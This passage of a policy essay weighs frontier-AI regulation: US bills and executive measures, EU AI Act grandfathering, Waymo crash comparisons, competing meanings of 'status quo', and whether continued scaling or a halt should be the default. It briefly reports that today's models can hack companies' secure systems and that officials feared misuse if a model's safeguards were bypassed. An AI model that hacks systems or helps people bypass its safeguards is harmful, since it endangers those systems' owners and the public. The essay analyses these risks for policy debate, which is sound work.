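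The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that such steps together amount to a licensing regime in practice. It has a point, because a company that expects the government to block a model will seek approval first, whatever the order says. But the government had to intervene to stop a release, whereas a drug stays off the market without any intervention. Both companies disliked the process. Anthropic asked for a transparent process set out in statute, and OpenAI said that such government access should not become the long-term default, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Neither rejected government tests altogether. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* describes a strategy paper in which OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release.

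Congress is considering both forms of regulation. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties, would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, but only after finding that the work "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The government would have to show the danger first, as OSHA had to with benzene. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

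Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter bill. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development until a new federal agency has set up a process for reviewing models. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Congress has passed none of these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026) reported that one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors was reworking it and might go ahead without the other.

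The laws in force therefore treat frontier AI much as Huber thought American law treated old hazards. This fits Wansley's account of new technologies that no licensing statute covers. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) found in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing rules covered risks such as those to privacy, consumer safety and cybersecurity, but not the risk of human extinction. The newer state laws go further, but none requires a developer to show that its next model won't cause a catastrophe.

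Critics can still say that advocates of a halt want a stricter standard than other industries face. Whether that is true depends on the proposal. If the halt would end once scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely, it would resemble drug licensing with a very demanding test. If it had no end date and no such test, it would be stricter than drug law, which gives every applicant some way to win approval.

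### Grandfathering in the EU AI Act

Article 111 of the AI Act permanently exempts some systems and models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply, and gives others extra time to comply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended article in full.

The permanent exemption covers high-risk systems put on the market before the high-risk rules apply. These systems become subject to the rules only if their design later undergoes "significant changes". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The Act's prohibitions, such as the one on certain manipulative systems, apply to both old and new systems.

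The 2026 amendments enlarged this exemption by moving its cut-off from 2 August 2026 to the dates when the postponed rules take effect. This gives providers sixteen more months to launch an exempt system for most listed uses, and two more years for AI in regulated products.

The exemption also covers new units of existing designs. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislature's stated reasons, shows that the exemption follows the "type and model". A provider that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off can therefore keep selling new units of the same design without further certification. The Clean Air Act was stricter in this respect, because it exempted existing boilers but not new ones built to an old design.

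Suppose a company launches software in November 2027 for sorting job applications, and a rival launches an equally good product in January 2028. The rival has to meet all the high-risk requirements. The first company can keep selling its software without meeting them as long as it doesn't change the design. If it later discovers a fault that only a redesign would fix, it could lose this exemption by redesigning the software, much as the owner of an old power plant could lose an exemption by making a major modification.

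The rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, are less generous. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text had even less time. Those with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had to start marking the output as artificial by 2 December that year.

### Whether strict tests keep older models in use

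Requiring tests for new AI models could cause the same problem as regulating new coal boilers. If the tests are expensive or slow, companies and their customers may keep using older models that never had to pass them. This would be harmful if the older models were less safe, just as the old boilers were dirtier.

There seems to be no study of AI like the research on boilers or cars. The closest evidence comes from June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Customers of the withdrawn models had to use older ones or switch to a competitor. This shows how a restriction can keep people on older models, but not that it made them less safe. Officials had objected to what people might do with the newer model if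 they bypassed its safeguards, so they presumably considered the older one less dangerous.

The comparison with boilers fails if newer models are more dangerous. A new boiler did the same job as the old one with less pollution. A new AI model may refuse harmful requests more reliably, yet be able to do much more damage when its safeguards fail. Whether replacing the old model makes people safer depends on whether the added reliability outweighs the added potential for damage, and this could differ between models.

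Developers also have less reason to keep old models than utilities had to keep old boilers. A boiler is a large investment that is useless for anything else, while the chips that run an old model can run a new one. Companies often retire models within a few years of release. The worry that old models will stay in use is more serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't recall the copies, so a strict test for new open models would leave older, untested ones in circulation.

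A halt would have a larger effect than a test, because no more capable model would arrive to replace the existing ones. How much this mattered would depend on which training the halt allowed. Scher and colleagues' proposal would still allow smaller training runs, so developers might be able to repair some faults in existing models, but a broader ban on post-training would prevent such repairs.

### Self-driving cars and human drivers

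Self-driving cars are well suited to Huber's remedy of comparing a new product with what it replaces. They make trips that human drivers would otherwise make, and researchers can count crashes per mile for both.

Kusano and colleagues, researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, published such a comparison in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in four American areas. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The 85% figure is imprecise because crashes that severe are rare.

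Insurance records gave a similar result. In 2024 Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, examined liability claims from 25.3 million miles of driverless travel. They found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% in a harder comparison, with people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Huber's remedy requires this care in choosing a baseline, since the car a robotaxi replaces might be a new one that has automatic braking or an old one that doesn't.

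Waymo took part in both studies, and the results apply only to its own cars on the roads where it chose to operate. The cars also drove too few miles for researchers to conclude much about deaths. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one for every 80 million. Even if driverless cars killed nobody, they would need to cover about 250 million miles before researchers could be 95% confident that their death rate was below that of human drivers.

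Surveys suggest that many people would not accept a self-driving car that was only slightly safer than a human driver. In 2019 Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some judging human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally tolerable. The risk had to be about a hundred times lower than the existing risk on the roads for half of the respondents to find it broadly acceptable. By Waymo's figures for serious injuries, its cars are six to seven times as safe as human drivers, which would meet the lower standard but not the higher one.

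Holding AI to a stricter standard than humans looks like new-source bias, and it could lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year and self-driving cars would kill 50. If the city waits until the cars would kill only 20, then 50 more people die in each year of waiting than if it had switched immediately. The city might still learn something useful in the meantime.

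People's confidence in their own driving may also explain part of the demand for extra safety. In 2021 Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan found that most people consider themselves safer than the average driver. Someone who believes this will want a self-driving car to be safer than average too, because the car would replace their own driving. Even if they are wrong about their driving, they are holding the car to a standard they think they already meet.

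### What a superintelligent system would replace

Self-driving and human-driven cars can be compared because they do the same job and their failures are frequent, separate and limited, so researchers can keep counting crashes. Neither condition holds for superintelligence, and it is hard even to say what to compare it with.

One possible baseline is human experts, such as radiologists for an AI that reads X-rays or programmers for one that writes software. But each of these comparisons covers only one task. Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Such a system might replace radiologists and programmers, along with the officials who were supposed to supervise them. No radiologist could cause a disaster on the scale that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, so a lower rate of misread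 X-rays would be little help in judging the main risk.

Another possible baseline is the previous AI model. Developers already test new models against old ones, which can reveal whether a model has become more honest or easier to misuse. The comparison is less useful when the new model can do something no earlier model could. If the older model could not take over a computer network, the fact that it never did so provides no standard for judging a model that can.

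A company might instead compare its system with one that a less careful rival would build. This resembles Huber's case for plastic bottles, where the alternative was a more dangerous product. But the comparison holds only if the rival goes ahead, and a global halt is meant to stop both companies. The comparison is a better argument against one country halting alone.

Bostrom compares superintelligence with the diseases, ageing and other dangers it might remove. These harms are real and some are well documented, but they are not a product that does the same job. A self-driving car replaces a human driver on every trip it makes, whereas a superintelligent system would reduce deaths from disease only if it worked as intended and people used it for medicine. Its benefits and dangers therefore both depend partly on whether it would work as intended, which is uncertain. A regulator could count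 deaths from disease but would have no equivalent of a crash rate for superintelligence to compare them with.

Huber's remedy can still help with narrower decisions. If a hospital wants to use a particular model, the regulator should compare it with the doctors it would assist or replace, not demand perfection. The remedy is much less useful for deciding whether to train a system with abilities nobody has seen.

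### A halt would also be new

Governments have restricted dangerous technologies before, and the inspection of nuclear material offers a partial model for inspecting chips. But no government or group of governments has stopped the world from improving a general-purpose technology that companies and consumers already use.

Hanson stresses how novel a global pause on AI would be. He knows of no committee that had the power to hold back a change until it judged the change good, and then allowed it. Authorities have usually kept blocking changes, and in the cases he knows of where they gave way, outside forces made them. The powers that a global pause would require seem "scary huge" to him. He also expects people to learn little during a pause, because most of what they know about AI comes from using it. For these reasons, an indefinite halt could itself be dangerous.

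If a regulator screened a halt as strictly as the FDA screens a food additive, the halt's advocates would have to prove that enforcement would not lead to war or give some government excessive power. They could gather some evidence if one country tried chip inspections, or if several agreed to a short pause with a fixed end. But a small trial would not show how governments would behave after ten years of policing the world's computing, just as tests on today's models cannot show how a much more capable one would behave.

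Developers could not pass the same test for continued scaling, because no company can prove in advance that a larger model's new abilities will be harmless. Someone who distrusts all new things equally would therefore demand proof of safety from both sides and refuse both.

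## What "status quo" can mean

On any given day, developers either continue training more capable models or they don't, so nobody can refuse both options. When people cannot justify either one, they often fall back on the status quo, the existing state of affairs. But "status quo" has at least four meanings, which can lead to different choices.

### Four meanings and a car

The present-state baseline is the world as it is now, held fixed. Against this baseline, a decision harms people if it leaves them worse off than they are today.

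The present-course baseline is the world as it would develop if nobody changed policy. It is a forecast, so it includes trends already under way, such as an ageing population or a rusting bridge. By this measure, a decision harms people if they would have done better without it, even if it leaves them better off than they are today.

The legal baseline is what the law in force allows, requires and forbids. People depart from it by breaking the law or by changing it. It can differ from the present course because people do not do everything the law allows, they do some things it forbids, and some permissions expire on a fixed date.

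The rest-of-the-world baseline is what other people will do regardless of which option the decision-maker chooses. Suppose a shopkeeper is deciding whether to close a corner shop. A supermarket that will open either way is part of the baseline, but if it will open only once the shop has closed, its opening is a consequence of closing the shop and is excluded.

Suppose a driver has taken her feet off the pedals and her car is rolling downhill at a steady 60 kilometres an hour towards a bank of fog. The air around her is still clear. The legal limit in fog is 40. A lorry behind her is doing 70, and its driver will not slow down.

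For a driver approaching fog at 60, "doing nothing" could mean stopping, continuing, slowing down or getting out of the way. If the baseline is the present state, in which her car is in clear air, she has to stop before the fog. If it is her present course, she drives into the fog at 60. If it is what the law requires, she slows to 40. A lorry behind her will come through at 70 whatever she does, so if the baseline is the lorry's journey without her on the road, she has to speed up or pull off.

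We can't define doing nothing as the driver keeping her feet still, because the effect depends on the car. In many electric cars, the motor slows the car as soon as the driver lifts her foot, so she would come to a halt if she then kept her feet still. The present state is also ambiguous. Her car is in clear air and moving at 60, and she can't keep both true for long. Anyone who uses a present-state baseline has to say which features of the present they are holding fixed.

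### "No action" in environmental review

American officials have faced this ambiguity since the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major decision before they make it. The agencies compare the proposal with alternatives, one of which is "no action". In 1981 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that then oversaw these reviews, recognised two kinds of no action in a memorandum to agencies, *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations*.

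When an agency updates its plan for a stretch of public land, "no action" means continuing the present management. The Council thought comparing the new plan with no management at all would be "a useless academic exercise". But when someone wants to build a new project, "no action" means the project does not go ahead.

These meanings usually amount to the same thing, since existing programmes carry on and unbuilt projects stay unbuilt unless someone decides otherwise. They differ when a project already exists and its permission is running out. In *American Rivers v. FERC* (1999), the owner of hydroelectric projects on Oregon's McKenzie River wanted a new licence, and conservation groups challenged the federal review. The regulator had compared the new licence with the river as it was, dams and diversions included, while the groups wanted it compared with the river as it had been before the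 projects. The court sided with the regulator. A licence that repeats the old terms does no damage if the baseline is the existing river, but it allows decades more damage if the baseline is the earlier one.

The Council also told agencies to count what others would predictably do if the government did not act. For example, if refusing permission for a railway would lead someone to build a road, the agency should include the extra lorry traffic in its account of no action. The road is a consequence of refusing, not part of the rest-of-the-world baseline, because nobody would build it if the railway went ahead. An agency that left out the road would understate the harm of refusing.

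Under California's environmental law, agencies instead normally compare a project with the physical conditions that exist when the review begins. In 2013 the state's supreme court considered a Los Angeles rail line whose planners had compared its effects only with the traffic they expected in 2030. The court held that an agency may rely on a future baseline alone only if it shows that a comparison with existing conditions would be misleading or uninformative. The court was concerned that a distant forecast can hide a project's effects on residents in the first years.

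The Council on Environmental Quality has since withdrawn the memorandum, apparently in June 2026. That month it withdrew a group of guidance documents and promised to review whether to reissue them, according to the Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026). The Council had already removed its regulations under the Act through an interim rule in February 2025, which it made final in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Individual agencies now have more freedom to set their own procedures. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that the Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land, rescinded over 80% of its own regulations under the Act in February 2026 and moved its policies into a handbook. But the no-action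 alternative is still in the Act itself, where Congress put it in 2023 without saying which of the two readings it meant.

### Forecasts in cost-benefit analysis

Federal agencies also have to estimate the costs and benefits of their major regulations. They follow instructions from the Office of Management and Budget called Circular A-4. The version in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but in *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump ordered the Office to bring it back.

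Hay and Xie (2023) compared the 2003 circular with the draft of its replacement and found that both encourage agencies to use a "no-action" baseline, the world without the proposed rule. This is a present-course baseline, because both versions also tell agencies to consider how markets, outside conditions, other regulations and compliance with existing rules may change.

In *Specifying the Baseline in Benefit Cost Analysis*, Whittington wanted the Office to use the term "dynamic baseline" because people forget that a baseline is a forecast. He points out that expecting today's conditions to continue is also a forecast, and usually an unlikely one. His example is an unregulated pollutant whose emissions are rising.

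Suppose emissions are 100 units a year now and would reach 140 in ten years. A cap at 100 would prevent 40 units a year by the tenth year, though it seems to achieve nothing if the baseline is today's level. If the government then tightens the cap to 80, the new rule prevents 20 units a year compared with keeping the old cap, and the two rules together prevent 60 compared with never having regulated. Whittington thinks agencies should report both comparisons, but warns against mixing them, for instance by setting the benefits of one rule against the costs of the other.

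"The cost of inaction" is just as ambiguous. If each unit of pollution does $1 million of damage, the cost of inaction in the tenth year could be $60 million, the damage that a cap at 80 would have prevented. It could be $40 million, the increase in damage from today's level. Or it could be the full $140 million of damage, with no baseline. Whittington has seen people use the phrase in all three ways, often without saying which they mean.

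Existing statutes complicate the comparison further. Suppose Congress has already ordered factories to cut emissions to 90 units, and an agency issues a rule repeating the order. The rule removes 50 units a year compared with the world before the statute, but none compared with what the statute already requires. The 2003 circular generally tells agencies to use the world before the statute as the baseline, and lets them add a second comparison for the parts of the rule they chose themselves. The 2023 version more readily allowed them to use the statute as the baseline.

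An analyst can still choose a forecast because it gives the desired answer. Someone who wants a rule to look good can predict that pollution would soar without it. Whittington proposes making several baselines standard practice, so that readers can see how much depends on each. He also notes that people may disagree about a baseline because they disagree about who owns what, and his own work on the subject draws on the Nile. Egypt and Sudan divided the river's flow in a 1959 treaty that Ethiopia, where most of the water comes from, never signed. Egypt sees an upstream dam as taking water it already has, while Ethiopia can answer that it is using its own water for the first time, and more rainfall data would not resolve that disagreement.

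### The last uncontested state

A preliminary injunction is a judge's order, made before trial, that tells one side to do something or refrain from it until the court decides the case. If a company plans to demolish a historic house, its opponents gain little from winning a trial held after the demolition. Courts often say the order's purpose is to preserve the status quo.

Many courts take "status quo" to mean the last uncontested state, the situation just before the dispute began. If a company started knocking down the walls of a house on Monday and its opponents went to court on Tuesday, the status quo is the house as it stood on Sunday. Preserving it means stopping work that is already under way. Judges use this earlier baseline because otherwise people could create a favourable status quo by acting quickly.

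Judges disagree about how to identify the status quo. In 2004 a federal appeals court considered the case of a New Mexico church whose members drank a tea containing a banned hallucinogen. Customs agents had seized a shipment of the tea. Some judges said the status quo was the members' worship before the seizure. Others said it was enforcement of the drug laws, because the church had imported the tea without the government's knowledge.

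New laws cause the same difficulty. In *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), Idaho asked the Supreme Court to let it enforce a law restricting medical treatment for transgender minors against everyone except the two who had sued. The status quo could have meant the situation before the legislature passed the law, after it passed, or after a lower court blocked it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Justice Kavanaugh considered each view defensible and saw no principled reason to apply any one to every new law. If the status quo were always the time before the law, courts would suspend even plainly constitutional laws. The opposite rule would let unconstitutional laws take effect immediately, and some of the harm might be irreversible. Justice Barrett had called the status quo a "tricky metric" in another case that year.

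Some lawyers would drop the idea. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank State*, cites Thomas Lee's criticism of it from 2001. One alternative is to compare the harm that each possible mistake would do. In a 1986 case Judge Richard Posner put this as a formula, under which the court grants the injunction if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

Here P is the probability that the person asking for the order will win at trial, H₁ is the irreparable harm to that person if the judge wrongly refuses it, and H₂ is the irreparable harm to the other side if the judge wrongly grants it. If P is 60%, H₁ is $100,000 and H₂ is $200,000, the expected harm is $60,000 from refusing the order (60% of $100,000) and $80,000 from granting it (40% of $200,000), so the judge refuses.

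The formula has no term for the status quo, so nobody has to define it. But it needs a probability, P, and two estimates of harm. Judges can usually make a rough guess at these because they have seen many similar disputes. When nobody can defend a figure for P, the formula can't be used, and people are again tempted to fall back on the status quo.

### Whether existing arrangements are neutral

*Lochner's Legacy* (1987), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that judges make a political choice when they treat existing arrangements as neutral. The title refers to *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law limiting bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. Most lawyers now think the decision was wrong. Critics usually say the judges should have deferred to the elected legislature, but Sunstein thought their deeper mistake was to use existing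 arrangements as a neutral baseline.

On his account, the judges took for granted the wealth and bargaining power that people had under the common law, the rules on property and contract that courts had developed over centuries. They saw a law that changed this distribution as government interference that needed special justification, and leaving the distribution alone as no action at all. But the common law is also the work of government. A baker accepts long hours partly because he owns little, and what he owns depends on rules that courts and police enforce. If the government declines to limit his hours, it still upholds those rules over others.

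Sunstein contrasted *Lochner* with a 1937 decision upholding a minimum wage for women. The Court observed that the public has to support workers who are paid less than they can live on, which amounts to a subsidy for their employers. A minimum wage takes money from employers if the baseline is whatever wage the market sets, but if the baseline is a wage people can live on, employers who pay less are taking money from the public. The Court had reasoned similarly in 1928 about a Virginia law that made landowners cut down cedar trees carrying a disease fatal to apple orchards. It said that doing nothing and letting the apple trees die would also have been a choice by the state.

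Sunstein thought that judges need a baseline, but that they have to defend the one they use and can't do so just by saying "this is how things are".

In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), the legal historian David Bernstein disputed Sunstein's history, arguing that judges of the period did not regard the common law as untouchable. In 1917, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a New York law that replaced injured workers' common-law right to sue their employers with fixed compensation. If Bernstein is right, Sunstein misdescribed the *Lochner* judges, but his general argument could still be correct because it doesn't depend on what they believed.

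Another reply is that existing arrangements are not neutral but are still worth defending, because people have made plans around them, their faults are at least familiar, and changing them takes resources. A reformer should therefore have to make a case, much as Gillette and Krier thought Huber should. This position is reasonable, but it does not refute Sunstein, because it is the kind of defence he asked for. However, while familiarity is a reason to keep an arrangement whose effects people have observed, it is a poor reason to continue a trend into conditions nobody has seen. People's plans also often depend on the present course continuing, and holding the present state fixed would disrupt them. For example, someone who borrows against a rising salary would suffer if their employer froze it.

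Sunstein's argument also applies more easily to governments than to individuals. A government enforces property rights every day, so it cannot plausibly claim to be uninvolved in the results. A stranger who walks past a drowning man has not enforced anything, and although many people think he does wrong, they still distinguish between letting someone drown and pushing him in. That distinction still holds despite the criticism of baselines in law. It does not apply to the driver approaching the fog, however, because she controls the car whichever pedal she uses.

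### Ending solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, probably by having aircraft release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms fine reflective particles. Nobody has done this on a scale that would affect the climate. Suppose governments begin in 2050 and keep going while carbon dioxide builds up. By 2100 the particles are masking 1°C of warming, and some governments want to stop.

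Stopping would quickly bring on the warming that the particles had masked, even though it sounds like an end to interference with nature. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide remains for centuries. Researchers call this rapid warming termination shock. Matthews and Caldeira calculated in 2007 that the planet could warm at up to 20 times the rate at that time. In 2013 Jones and colleagues compared 11 climate models that simulated fifty years of reduced sunlight, enough to offset steadily rising carbon dioxide, followed by a sudden end. In all of them, the sudden end led to rapid warming, more rain and snow worldwide and a loss of sea ice.

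The four meanings differ here, as they did in the car example. If governments keep the temperature at its present level, they have to spray more each year for as long as carbon dioxide keeps rising. If they keep spraying the present amount, the temperature slowly rises. If they keep to the present course, they do whatever the programme already plans. The legal default could be either to continue or to stop. If a treaty authorised spraying only until the end of 2100, governments would have to vote to continue, but could stop without deciding anything.

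What other countries would do matters most when one country is considering withdrawing alone. Parker and Irvine argued in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that a termination shock is less likely than earlier writers had assumed. If one country stopped, others would have some months to take over before much warming occurred, provided they had equipment ready. One country's withdrawal would then change little, but it would cause the full shock if nobody else could fly the aircraft.

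The courts' definition of the status quo as the last uncontested state doesn't help either. That state would be the climate of 2049, before anyone sprayed, and governments could not restore it by grounding the aircraft, because the air would contain far more carbon dioxide than it did in 2049.

Stopping abruptly is clearly the riskier act here, although it sounds like leaving nature alone. Continuing to spray is also risky, even though it has become the status quo, because every further decade of rising carbon dioxide adds to the masked warming and makes an accidental interruption worse. Governments would probably do better to reduce the spraying gradually. Exposing the 1°C over fifty years would add about 0.2°C a decade, close to the pace of warming in recent decades. They might miss this option if they argued only about whether spraying or stopping was the default.

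The case is fairly easy because people can use physics to forecast what happens when the spraying ends. They can then compare the options directly, so it hardly matters which one they call "doing nothing". The label matters more when no forecast is reliable.

### Matching the meaning to the purpose

The present course is the right baseline for working out what a decision causes. If the present state is the baseline instead, a policy gets credit or blame for trends that would have continued anyway. For example, a cap that holds emissions steady seems to achieve nothing, even if emissions would have risen without it. A forecast of the present course should include predictable responses, such as the building of a road if a railway is refused. The weakness of this baseline is that somebody has to make the forecast, and where the future is very uncertain, an honest analyst will need several.

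The present state is a better baseline for judging whether people's lives are improving, or whether a government has kept a promise that the air will get no dirtier. It is also useful for checking forecasts, because people can measure it. It is misleading when keeping things as they are would take constant effort.

The legal baseline shows who needs permission and who would have to persuade a legislature. It is a poor guide to danger, since a hazard can be legal just because nobody has regulated it yet.

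The rest-of-the-world baseline suits a single decision-maker who wants to know how much difference their choice can make. It becomes less useful as more of the relevant people decide together. One fishing crew can reasonably argue that the others will empty the sea anyway, but a whole fleet agreeing on a quota can't, because it includes those others. An AI company and a group of governments may likewise need different baselines for the same training run.

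None of the four meanings settles what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. A rule that favours the status quo needs a reason, and the reason determines which meaning is relevant. If the aim is to protect people's plans, the relevant status quo is what they reasonably expected to happen. If the aim is to avoid irreversible harm, people have to ask which option they could still undo later, and that could be either halting or continuing. Courts can justify freezing a dispute because the freeze will be short and a trial will follow. That reason doesn't support a default meant to last for decades with no decision due at the end.

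## Whether continued scaling or a halt is the default

Each side treats its own position as the default. Supporters of continued scaling say that a halt is an intervention and that anyone who wants one has to justify it. Supporters of a halt say the same about training a more capable model.

### The case for continued scaling

Nora Belrose (2023) argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that governments don't pause most new technologies, so the burden of proof is on people who want a moratorium. She was then head of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, at the research group EleutherAI. She concludes that nobody should call for a moratorium unless its benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh its drawbacks and no other measure would do better.

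This reason depends on which earlier cases AI resembles. Yonatan Cale commented on the essay that people don't usually bring more intelligent life forms to live among them, which would put the burden on the builders. But people also don't usually stop anyone from writing a computer program, which would put the burden on advocates of a pause. A commenter on another copy of the essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire (Guest Post)*, objected that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe. If so, the fact that governments left them alone is little guide to how to treat a technology that does carry that risk.

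The commenters also disagreed about historical precedents for a halt. Gerald Monroe offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a very powerful and useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. David Manheim suggested human cloning and CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, though he admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind. CFCs also had more expensive substitutes that did the same job, while frontier AI may have none. But these examples mostly bear on whether a halt could succeed. If bans on useful technologies nearly always fail, that is a practical reason not to attempt one, even if developers have the burden of proof.

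Supporters of scaling can also argue that it will continue if no government intervenes, although it still depends on thousands of people at AI companies working every day to build the next model. That forecast may not hold for long. Barnett and Scher call today's light regulation the default and list ease of implementation as one of its advantages, but they have seen no credible account of how it could last. They expect governments to get more involved as AI becomes important to armies and economies. If they are right, the world is already heading for some kind of state control, and the choice is partly between kinds of intervention.

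The law more clearly makes scaling the default, because in most places nobody needs permission to train a frontier model. Mechanize co-founder Matthew Barnett pointed out in the discussion of Belrose's essay that existing law does not provide for a compulsory pause. Developers can therefore continue unless advocates of a halt persuade legislators to stop them. But if Congress passed a halt, the legal default would change without changing how dangerous the next training run would be.

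A better reason to favour scaling is that a halt would need new coercive rules. Matthew Barnett considers it an elementary moral point that anyone who invents a rule and forces everyone to obey it owes them a justification. Advocates of a halt partly agree. Scher and colleagues say that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies and that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify an exception.

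People who never agreed to the risk can make a similar demand of the developers. A presumption of liberty is easiest to defend when people mainly endanger themselves, as a mountaineer does. If a training run could kill people on the other side of the world, leaving the developer free to proceed means those people have to bear the danger. The presumption is also no objection to a company stopping voluntarily, because nobody is being coerced.

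### The professor, the gun and the bicycle

Holly Elmore, an advocate of a pause, replied that Belrose could have stopped after the sentence about the burden of proof, since that was where they disagreed. Florian Habermacher called the step an invalid deduction. He thought people should favour a pause whenever its expected benefits outweigh its expected drawbacks, even slightly, as long as they count every kind of drawback. He added that governments may have failed to pause other technologies for bad reasons, or may have met few with such a large potential downside.

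Matthew Barnett answered with a story about a national leader deciding whether to censor a radical professor. The leader is sure that the professor's views are worthless. An adviser calculates that censorship would do slightly more good than harm, even after allowing for indirect effects such as frightening other professors into silence. The leader can't find a mistake in the analysis. Barnett thinks the leader should probably leave the professor alone anyway, because such calculations often miss something and this one shows only a small benefit. He would also presume against banning a new technology, and would give up that presumption only for strong evidence about the technology or after a very long examination.

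Habermacher replied with the example of a hunter who may starve unless he shoots a tiger. After considering everything he knows about his gun's design, the hunter thinks there is a 51% chance that it will fire into his own face and a 49% chance that it will hit the tiger. Habermacher thinks the hunter should give up on the gun, or at least wait until he has examined it further, even if he can't say what is wrong with it. The hunter's estimate already takes into account that most new inventions have turned out well.

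Barnett saw no parallel. He said people have a moral and legal presumption against censorship, but none about whether to shoot a tiger now or later. He asked whether Habermacher would have wanted to pause bicycles until somebody proved them safe. His point was that simple rules are often more reliable than calculations, not that AI is as safe as a bicycle. Habermacher's last reply was that if estimates of a pause tend to leave out some of its downsides, people should add those and allow for more uncertainty, but then have no reason to demand that the benefits be much larger than the downsides.

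Habermacher is right that people shouldn't count the same doubt twice, once in the estimate and again in the burden of proof. But his remedy requires them to know roughly how much harm the estimate leaves out. Barnett's rule is for cases where they don't know, and it works well if their mistakes usually go in one direction. Mistakes about censorship probably do, since many rulers have been too sure that silencing someone would do no harm. It is harder to say which way people err about AI. Someone who recommends a pause could overlook cures it would delay, and someone who recommends scaling could overlook a dangerous capability of the next model.

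The leader can also still act next year if the professor turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought. Similarly, a faulty bicycle hurts its rider and perhaps a pedestrian, and the manufacturer can then fix the design. The main fear about superintelligence is that nobody could correct the first serious mistake. Whether that fear is justified is part of the dispute, so neither example can establish that AI deserves the same presumption.

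In 2023, Barnett could describe the case against AI as resting on abstract arguments. There is now more evidence. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, states that today's models can hack into technology companies' secure systems. Barnett said that evidence of this kind, about the technology itself, could outweigh his presumption. It supports restrictions aimed at hacking much more directly than it supports a halt to prevent extinction.

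### The case for a halt

Continued scaling requires people to act. To build a larger model, they have to raise money, obtain thousands of specialised chips, install them in data centres and start a training run. If everyone at the frontier companies stayed at home for a year, no company would have a more capable model at the end of it. Advocates of a halt can therefore argue that each training run is a new act, and that whoever undertakes it should justify it.

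Training runs are deliberate, but that isn't enough to make a halt the default. A baker also decides to bake each loaf of bread, but nobody expects a justification for each one, because the next loaf will be like the last. A larger AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had, so experience with earlier models gives less assurance. The case for a halt therefore depends on how much each new model differs from the one before. If developers took very small steps and tested each model thoroughly, each run would be just as deliberate, but there would be less reason to treat it as a new danger.

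Advocates of a halt may add that declining to build a new model leaves the world's present systems as they are. That is true of the models themselves for a while, but what people can do with a fixed amount of computing changes quickly. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations needed to train a model of given capability falls to a third of its previous level every year. If the limit on training stays at 10²⁴ operations and this trend continues, then after n years developers could match a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today with only

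10²⁴ / 3ⁿ

After five years this is about 4 × 10²¹ operations, below the 10²² at which the proposed agreement would start to monitor a run. A run at the legal limit would then produce a model that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. For these reasons they would restrict research as well as training. They fear that without such restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

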